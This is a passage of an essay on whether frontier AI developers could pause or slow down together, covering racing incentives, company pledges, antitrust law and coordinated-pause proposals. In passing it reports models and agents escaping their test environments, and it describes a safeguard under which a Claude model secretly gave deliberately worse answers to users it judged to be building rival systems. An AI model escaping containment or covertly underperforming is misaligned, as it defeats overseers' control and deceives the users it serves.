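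A firm with inadequate safeguards therefore has no good excuse, under either plea, for skipping a short pause. It could still argue that a particular pause would be pointless because its staff would have nothing useful to do. That argument would have been hard to make in the summer of 2026, when both companies were discovering that their models could escape their test environments.

### A long pause under the four questions

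The board of either company could also stop all capabilities work for three months. Money would not be a serious obstacle for Anthropic. Under the payment schedule assumed earlier for a firm that narrows, Anthropic's computing bills would be about $17 billion a quarter in the first year. It earned roughly that much in the third quarter of 2026 and had close to $250 billion to draw on. Most customers would presumably stay for three months, though some might leave for newer models. How long OpenAI could afford to stop depends, as with narrowing, on contract terms it has not disclosed. For either company, a pause of several years would be much like narrowing, with the same bills.

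The rival plea is much stronger here. With competitors only weeks behind, Anthropic would probably lose its lead well before the three months were over. Suppose its chance of leading fell from 40% to 30%. The overall risk would rise from 11% to 12%, and to offset that Anthropic would have to bring its own risk below 1.7%, which would be hard to do in three months. The pause could also lead rivals or their governments to reduce the rivals' risk. If that risk fell from 15% to about 13.5%, the public would be slightly safer than without the pause. Nobody has good evidence about whether that would happen, and a board could reasonably judge it unlikely.

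A long pause is easier to reverse than closing, selling or narrowing. Anthropic would keep its weights, its chips and most of its staff, and could resume training if no competitor or government had responded after a month. It would have lost some ground and some credibility, and opponents of a pause are right that a second attempt would be taken less seriously. But OpenAI's quick return after a four-week halt makes it hard to believe that Anthropic itself could not recover, as opponents sometimes imply.

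If a developer is no more careful than its rivals, pausing for three months would not endanger anyone, so its only possible objection would be its own losses.

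## Pausing together and asking governments to enforce it

If all the leading developers paused together, none would have to fear that a careless rival would overtake it. One firm cannot make that happen alone, but it can offer to take part and ask governments to impose a pause on everyone. Courts expect a threatened person to go to the police when the police can realistically help, and a firm that feels trapped by competition can likewise ask for rules that bind its competitors.

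### Why each firm races

Amanda Askell and others have described AI development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each developer thinks it would do better by not cooperating. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training for six months, but none did. Felstead (2026) applies their account to this case in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, arguing that no laboratory paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

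Two hypothetical developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is by each firm's own standards, counting both its profits and the danger.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B slows, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B. Both race and score 2, though each would have scored 3 if both had slowed.

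Suppose the two firms have agreed to slow, inspectors monitor them, and either firm will go back to racing as soon as it learns that the other has cheated. Let *d* be the chance that the inspectors catch cheating early. A firm that cheats scores 2 if it is caught, because both firms then race openly, and 4 if it is not, so cheating scores 4 − 2*d* on average. That is less than the 3 points for slowing if *d* is above one half. Inspection has to be more reliable when there is more to gain from cheating. If secretly getting ahead were worth 10 points instead of 4, *d* would have to be above seven eighths.

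With the original scores and a 90% chance of catching a cheat, the table becomes:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 3, B 3 | A 1.9, B 2.2 |
| **A races** | A 2.2, B 1.9 | A 2, B 2 |

Slowing is now A's best choice if B slows, but racing is still slightly better if B races. Verification can keep a joint slowdown going, but firms will start one only if each has a reason to think the others will join. A public offer could give them that reason.

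### What the companies have offered and asked for

According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 essay on AI systems that build their own successors that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. If that is true, Anthropic would rather slow down with its rivals than race ahead while they slow, so its score for racing alone in the first table should be below 3. A firm with that preference does not want to cheat and needs only proof that the others have slowed.

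The offer is loose, though, because the word "expect" makes it a forecast rather than a promise. Anthropic also thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to take part, so a single holdout abroad might release Anthropic from the offer. It pointed out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. It planned to spend the following months discussing better options with policymakers and other companies.

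On 28 July, employees of several developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Almost half came from Anthropic, where about 10% of employees had signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed, but Musk's company was absent.

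The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI added that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

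Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thought the letter was far too soft. He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz replied, probably correctly, that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less important signers. But the signers asked for tools to use later, which did nothing to slow the race already under way.

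Amodei went further on 12 September with a three-step plan:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and its training. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
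3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The evaluators are supposed to supply the proof that the other two steps need. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Within nine hours, the leaders of three competitors had backed Amodei (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to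 write rules that suit themselves.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a related objection from the other side of politics, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position does favor the leader. But Amodei has also asked for things that a company seeking a comfortable arrangement would not want. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he opposed any broad ban on stricter state laws and said that complying with new AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

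The companies have also asked the authorities for help more directly. Two days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules, including independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). President Trump rejected such calls and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

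The companies instead got the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and oversight by independent directors. None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The companies also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

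OpenAI began proposing limits in November. On the 22nd, Pachocki suggested shared ceilings that developers would promise not to cross until they reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. The ceilings would be based partly on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. He gave no initial level or date, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI proposes a 'speed limit' for AI and warns that AI may start accelerating itself in 2027"). Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows.

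In his second essay, published the same day, Amodei asked for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve the next. He also wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous release, or even the training and internal use of a model, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary decisions.

None of these statements legally obliges any developer to slow down. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has promised a waiting period of its own, which are at least steps outsiders can observe. But it could withdraw those commitments, as it withdrew its 2023 promise to pause.

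### What antitrust law forbids

A firm might say that it would agree to slow down if the law allowed it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example.

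Felstead thinks a formal pause could fall into that category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Even under the rule of reason, a safety justification might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that courts might treat a catastrophic risk to outsiders differently, but a company that relied on this would risk paying triple damages.

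The antitrust risk depends on the form of the pause. A firm that pauses by itself has agreed to nothing, even if it hopes that others will follow. Firms that each sign a contract with the same auditor, who can halt all of them when one fails a test, have a better defence than firms that make promises directly to one another. A pause required by Congress would raise almost no antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The features that make a private agreement work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

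On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They alleged that the company leaders' public statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cited the July letter as an earlier stage of the alleged coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

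The case looks weak based on what is publicly known. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Praising a rival's essay does not commit anyone to a particular limit or date. The case would be stronger if private messages showed that the companies had agreed on those details.

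These plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down alone, or if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation or seek an antitrust exemption. The Supreme Court has protected lobbying for regulation since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), which allows competitors to lobby together even for laws that would reduce competition. So no firm can use antitrust law as an excuse for not asking the government for binding rules.

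Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin. They may have meant different things, since a company takes little risk by sharing test methods and much more by promising a rival not to train a model.

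In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead argued that new guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission might be enough for some kinds of cooperation. The agencies could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. They have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. But guidance would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing, so it would suit joint testing better than a joint halt.

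Companies could also use existing procedures. The Justice Department lets a firm describe a planned agreement and ask whether the department would challenge it. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and firms that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Antitrust law rules out a private contract to stop training, or at least makes it very risky, but it leaves companies several other ways to coordinate. A developer that blames the law for its failure to coordinate should be able to show which of these ways it tried.

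### Two plans for a joint pause

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out one of the earliest detailed schemes in 2023, when models were much weaker. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and selling it, stops work on similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on sale, and holds back related research.
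3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the dangerous model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step makes it easier for developers to be honest. A developer that reports a danger does not fall behind, because its competitors stop as well. In August 2026, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the top level of danger in its own rules, the scheme would have required Anthropic and Google to pause any similar models, but each company decided for itself.

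Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure, through a contract between developers and a shared auditor, to a legal requirement. They left open how dangerous a model must be to fail a safety evaluation and how similar another model must be for the pause to cover it. Those gaps matter because a competitor told to stop would have a strong incentive to argue that its model was different. They also named antitrust law as a major obstacle, though a legal requirement would largely remove it.

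Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a much more drastic agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

The coalition would begin by finding the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing ones through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which would remain legal, or training new ones.

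The rules for training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. A run of fewer than 10²² would need no permission, one between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing, the coalition would also ban some research.

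This plan allows better inspection than any voluntary scheme, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips that are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI could still defeat it, that the political will does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that some of the powers it involves could serve authoritarian ends. No company can bring about such a treaty, and a firm could reasonably support a shorter or milder one instead.

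### Slowing down without China

Some people who want American companies to slow down doubt the companies could do so for long. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei warned that if the companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese developers, the Chinese projects would "pull ahead" and create a serious security risk. In the same essay he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But by most estimates the American lead is only a little over half a year. American companies could not gain all the time he would like just by slowing down together, unless the lead grew or China slowed too.

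Amodei wants talks with China but also restrictions on its access to advanced chips. Lifland thinks Amodei's second essay relies too heavily on what the United States can do alone. Lifland believes AI development must be slowed for many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume, but no faster than they needed to stay ahead.

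Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up. Sacks and others instead conclude from the short lead that any slowdown only helps adversaries with fewer qualms.

An American pause would probably shorten the US lead by less than the length of the pause, because Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to copy. Chip restrictions might slow them further. China's willingness to pause too is much harder to predict. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but letting foreign inspectors into data centres would be a much bigger concession.

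This dispute is mostly about slowdowns of a year or more. If American developers all paused for three months, they would probably still be ahead of China when they resumed. Competition with China is therefore a good argument against a long domestic pause but not a short one.

### An offer that others could check

A single developer could back up a stated willingness to slow down by publishing a conditional offer. Once named competitors were under the same restrictions, it would go 90 days without starting a pretraining run or doing reinforcement learning on its strongest models. Embedded evaluators would inspect its training records and chip use and publish their findings. The developer would also specify who decides whether a competitor has complied and how long the offer stays open.

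Such an offer carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated public statements as invitations to collude even when no competitor accepted. The firm could reduce that risk by addressing the offer to the government, asking it to impose the same 90-day pause on everyone and promising not to oppose the order in court.

If nobody accepted, the firm could carry on as before. Critics could fairly call the offer empty, since the firm gives up so little by making it. The firm could respond by letting the evaluators in first, so that competitors knew in advance that they could trust the checks. Anthropic has done this, but neither its June statement nor its later proposals are a complete offer with named competitors and a fixed period. OpenAI has proposed ceilings without saying how high they should be.

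### A joint pause under the four questions

Any developer can offer to pause jointly and ask for binding rules, but a joint pause depends on competitors and governments. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the Trump administration has preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and some lawmakers are discussing a special Senate committee on AI. A refusal in September is therefore weak evidence of what a firm could obtain in the spring.

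Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all publicly backed some form of pacing, so nobody at these firms could claim to be unaware that a joint pause was an option.

A joint pause would answer the rival plea far better than one firm pausing alone. With the earlier invented figures, the overall risk is 11% if nobody pauses. If everyone pauses together, each developer's chance of leading stays the same, and if they all use the time to cut their own risk by a tenth, the overall risk falls to 9.9%. But if a developer outside the agreement, with a 20% risk, gains a one-in-ten chance of leading during the pause, the overall risk is 10.9%, barely lower than without a pause. A larger gain by that outsider would make the pause harmful, which is why the dispute over China matters.

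As for the financial plea, the firm would still have to pay for its computing capacity during the pause. But the other participating companies would not be releasing newer models for its customers to switch to, so its revenue should hold up much better than if it paused alone. Most leading developers could probably bear the cost for a few months, although OpenAI's undisclosed contracts make its position harder to judge.

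An offer to pause jointly takes some staff time and requires the company to let outsiders see how it trains its models. These demands are too small to excuse a developer that never makes an offer. If a developer makes a precise offer, opens itself to inspection and asks the government for binding rules, and its competitors and the government all refuse, it can say with some justification that a joint pause was not available. It would still have to consider a short pause of its own, and renew the offer when a new Congress or a frightened competitor made acceptance more likely.

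## What refusing an alternative shows about the firm

A developer that never offers a joint pause, or skips a short one that would do it little harm, has refused an option that was open to it. But a firm can face a real threat and still act for other reasons, and even a free choice can reveal little about what the chooser wants. Critics therefore go too far when they infer, as they often do, that the firm is only pretending to be under pressure.

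The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished acting under a threat from acting because of it in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his example, a man called Jones decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone unaware of this then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does. In one version, Jones is so stubborn that the threat has no effect on him. In another, it terrifies him so much that he forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. In a third, he would have given in to the threat, but he acts because he had already decided to. Frankfurt held that this third Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

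Frankfurt then described a case with no alternative at all. A man named Black can make Jones do what Black wants, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides as Black hoped, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done anything else, yet he seems fully responsible. Frankfurt concluded that a lack of alternatives excuses people only if they acted solely because of it, which is close to Olsaretti's point about Wendy and her electrified fence. On this view, a developer that would have trained the model anyway has no excuse, even if it can prove that its investors would otherwise have left and its rivals would have overtaken it.

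Frankfurt could tell his readers why Jones acted, but outsiders have to work out a company's reasons from its conduct. Economists have long had a method for this, called revealed preference. If a shopper takes an apple when she could have had an orange, they infer that she prefers the apple. Amartya Sen criticised the method in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), using the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent on principle, an observer who infers their preferences from their behaviour will wrongly conclude that each just likes silence better.

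The same mistake is possible about firms that race, since each may race even though it would prefer that everyone slowed down. Racing alone doesn't distinguish such a firm from one that would race even without competitors. Sen thought that people also learn about one another by talking, but a company with shares to sell has an interest in what it tells people, so its conduct when circumstances change is usually better evidence than its explanations.

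### Four reasons to refuse

A developer that refuses an available alternative may want profit or power. It may sincerely believe the replacement argument, that careless rivals would take its place. It may want everyone to slow down but expect to lose out if it slows down alone. Or it may be unable to stop, because its bills or contracts would ruin it before it could. Each explanation predicts different conduct when circumstances change.

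| Explanation | The pressure eases | Rivals offer to stop | A cheap partial step is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for profit or power | Carries on and finds a new reason | Stalls, or accepts only terms that protect its lead | Takes it if customers or officials will notice |
| Sincere belief in the replacement argument | Slows once the careless rivals are far enough behind | Accepts if the deal binds the careless rivals and inspectors can check it | Takes it, noticed or not, unless it hands those rivals the lead |
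| Collective trap | Slows once it can do so without losing its place | Accepts quickly, even if the rivals are as careful as it is | Takes it if it loses little ground, and asks for rules that bind everyone |
| Real inability | Stops once it has the money or the contract ends | Wants to accept, and asks for help with its bills | Takes whatever it can afford and shows why it cannot do more |

A firm that believes the replacement argument is easy to confuse with one in a collective trap, since both say they can't stop alone. But they would respond differently to a deal with their nearest competitors if those competitors were just as careful as they are. The firm in a trap would gladly agree, because it fears falling behind any competitor. The firm that believes the replacement argument would care much more about whether the deal covered the worst developer.

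Inability is the easiest of the four to check. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that before boards approve a launch, they have their finance chief model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue and what would happen to the company's cash. A firm that had done this could show an auditor its figures, some of which might be alarming. Mills reports that Anthropic warned investors that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others and bring forward its debt repayments, so a small shortfall could grow quickly. But a board that has never calculated the cost of a delay can only guess that the firm couldn't afford one.

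### Amodei's promise to stop

In his November essay, Amodei called halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He promised in brackets after the third reason that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei calls stopping infeasible, which would excuse Anthropic for continuing, and also undesirable, which would justify its decision to continue. A company that could not stop would not need the justification, just as a man locked in a room does not need to explain why he would rather stay there. By giving both answers, Amodei puts Anthropic in the position of Frankfurt's third Jones, who faced a real threat but had reasons of his own. If Anthropic's own reasons would have been enough, the infeasibility of stopping does not excuse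 the company.

Amodei concedes more in the bracketed remark. He says Anthropic would stop if he lost his faith in safe AI, even though it would still have the same investors, chip contracts and competitors. By his own account, then, none of these prevents it from stopping, and the company knows it has that option. He also implies that Anthropic could bear the consequences of stopping if the danger were great enough. Anthropic keeps training because he judges that the danger is not that great and that stopping would let worse people lead. He may be correct, but he is then arguing that the work is right rather than asking forgiveness for it.

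A defender of Anthropic could fairly reply that Amodei promises only that the company would stop if safe AI turned out to be impossible, not that it would stop whenever safety is uncertain. But a justification has to settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. Amodei might also be wrong about what his company would do. In 2023 OpenAI's board could not enforce a decision it was entitled to make, and Anthropic's staff and founders might resist a halt too. If he is wrong, stopping is less of an option than he thinks, and the public should not take comfort from his promise.

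The argument has to be consistent with Amodei's own estimates. He has put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, yet he writes in the essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Both can be true if he expects the world to make many of the wrong choices. Anthropic's case then depends on whether its presence improves those choices enough to outweigh how much its research speeds up the race. To give the promise some force, the company would have to decide beforehand which test result or estimate of risk would make it stop, and preferably let an outsider judge whether it had reached that point.

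According to Sharma, Anthropic's safety policy normally leaves it to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether the company's risk assessments and plans are adequate. But if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the replacement argument, the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks that other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Outside shareholders will find it hard to hold the trust to any of its duties, since they can sue to enforce its agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year.

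### The prospectus and the delay

Mowshowitz took Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone. In his reading, it would let in embedded evaluators, but anything more had to apply across the industry. Five weeks later, and eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced its six-week delay and 14-day waiting period without making either depend on its competitors.

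On Mowshowitz's reading, once investors had paid, Anthropic acted differently from what it had told them. But six weeks is short compared with the slowdown Amodei wants for the industry, and a company that refuses to slow down much on its own can still slow down a little. Sharma reports that the filing also said the company might, case by case, delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use, so investors who read it had some warning.

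The timing is harder to interpret. Anthropic had planned to start the training in November, the month of the share sale, so it may have decided on the delay before investors paid. If it did, the money was not what allowed it to slow down, and it kept quiet until the sale was over. If it decided afterwards, it acted as a firm might once it no longer had to worry about frightening investors, though it had not been short of cash before the sale. The shares rose on the news, so anyone who bought them at the offering would struggle to show that they lost money because of any earlier silence.

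Critics may have had as much influence as investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared days before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, where they were addressed by Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over safety. Either a sincere or a cynical company would naturally respond to such critics by delaying a model. Ortutay quotes Amodei as saying that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

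The delay refutes the claim that Anthropic cannot slow down at all unless others do. Anthropic's motive for the delay would be easier to judge from the date of the decision and managers' arguments for it than from the date of Amodei's essay.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's finances are weaker than Anthropic's, but it too halted some of its training for weeks at a time in 2026, so inability does not explain a refusal to pause briefly. Those halts are little evidence of its motives, because its agents had escaped and almost any company that wanted to keep its customers would have stopped to find out how.

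OpenAI's response to other firms' offers is more informative. One would expect a firm caught in a collective action problem to welcome Anthropic's conditional offer in June and ask for terms. OpenAI instead described pacing as something for the future, and waited until November to propose ceilings with no figures attached. Antitrust law does not explain this delay well, since Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin. OpenAI's new principles also omit its Charter's promise to assist a safer competitor.

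However, OpenAI has taken a partial step that required little of it. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, reports that the company joined Anthropic in agreeing to embedded evaluators. Its conduct roughly fits a firm that would welcome a slowdown if somebody else arranged it. It could also fit a firm that wanted to look cooperative without losing sales, or one that shared Pachocki's belief in the need for defences against other people's AI.

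xAI, now part of SpaceX, is a clearer test of the financial plea. Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023 and announced xAI that July. He had no established AI business and no investors in one, so financial pressure cannot explain why he founded the company. Musk instead gave a version of the rival plea. He said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build a safe AI himself.

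If Musk believed that, his company should have taken the cheap safety steps, including the ones few customers would notice. But xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework, which it published in August, and in July it released Grok 4 without the safety report that other developers usually publish with a new model. Writing these documents costs very little compared with building a data centre. The delays are hard to reconcile with a company founded to be safer than the others, though they might have been due to disorganisation in a young company. SpaceX now rents a great many chips to Anthropic, which would make sense whether Musk trusts Anthropic more than he trusts its rivals or SpaceX just wants the income.

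### Publicity, or a freeze on competition

Many people doubt that the companies' warnings are sincere. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are. The suspicion grew in June, when Anthropic published its case for being able to slow AI development three days after confidentially filing to go public.

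The Conversation's article makes the more specific charge that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies commercially. It could head off harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A slowdown would also give the leaders time to earn back what they had spent. And if progress was running out, they could cite safety as a respectable reason for not having better products to sell.

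The suggestion about progress now looks weak, since Anthropic's test scores jumped again that autumn. The point about earning back money is also weak, because a company can spend less on training without publishing warnings about catastrophe. The worry about competition is stronger, since Amodei openly wants tighter chip controls. His call for strict regulation counts against that worry, but Anthropic could prefer even a demanding law to the ban that Sanders proposes.

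The slowdown Amodei has in mind may also require less sacrifice than it seems to. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) quotes his promise in the September essay that "progress will still seem fast". Someone who wanted credit for restraint without giving up much would write the same thing, but so would someone trying to persuade a hostile White House.

The companies' defenders point to money the companies have given up. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the government told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to the national security supply chain. According to the June 2026 essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of that year's revenue were at risk.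 Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain label in September. The dispute was still going on in October.

That is a real sacrifice, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy because of it. But the essay also points out that customers could see this refusal and reward it. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May. Also in February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the market hardly reacted. Customers have no easy way to reward a company for not training a model. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon is therefore good evidence that it will make sacrifices for some principles, but weaker evidence that it would do so for the principle at issue here, restraint in training.

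One act can fit two motives, as a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 shows. When Anthropic released the model in June, the accompanying technical document mentioned that if the model classified someone's work as developing a rival's frontier system, it would give deliberately worse answers without telling them. Researchers found the passage within hours. About a day later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible to users, but kept the restriction. A company would hinder its rivals in this way if it wanted to protect its market, but also if it truly believed those rivals would build something catastrophic.

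Defenders can also point to sacrifices inside the company. Amodei says that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, before it began moving more than 100 others. Engineers who can train frontier models are scarce, and a company acting purely for show could have given up less. Mowshowitz, a demanding critic, concludes in his response to the second essay that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term sacrifices, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances.

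Anthropic's other reply concerns the difficulty of acting alone. In its June paper, it said a slowdown would "likely" be a good thing if it gave society more time, but warned that one which "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe (quoted in Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*). According to Fudan University's summary of the paper, a pause by one laboratory "would accomplish much less" than a joint one. This is a respectable answer to people who ask why Anthropic hasn't stopped for a year, but a poor answer to a request for something small, because acting alone would still accomplish something.

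### What the evidence cannot settle

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause under its safety policy. The estimated chance fell from about a third to about 2% by June, when forecasters read the company's weaker promise as a sign of what it would do. Within three months Anthropic had halted some of its training. This partial halt may not have counted under the market's terms, but it was more than the forecasters expected.

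The most useful evidence would be how a developer behaves when all its serious rivals have verifiably stopped, but nobody has seen that yet. A precise joint offer to stop would be an easy way to find out, since a firm that had given its rivals as the reason it couldn't stop would have to accept or explain why not.

Even a full record of what everyone said might not separate a desire for profit from a sincere belief in the replacement argument, because the desire can produce the belief. A founder whose fortune depends on staying at the frontier has a financial incentive to accept the argument and little incentive to look for flaws in it. He may sincerely believe it, so calling him a hypocrite would be unfair, but it would be unwise to treat his confidence as independent evidence that the argument is sound.

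Some philosophers doubt that a company can have a motive. Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that only a company's members form intentions and act on them, so only they can be morally responsible. Peter French had argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company does have its own reasons when its procedures and policies turn individuals' choices into a corporate decision. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a similar view in *Group Agency* (2011), showing that a group following sensible voting rules can reach a judgement that most of its members reject.

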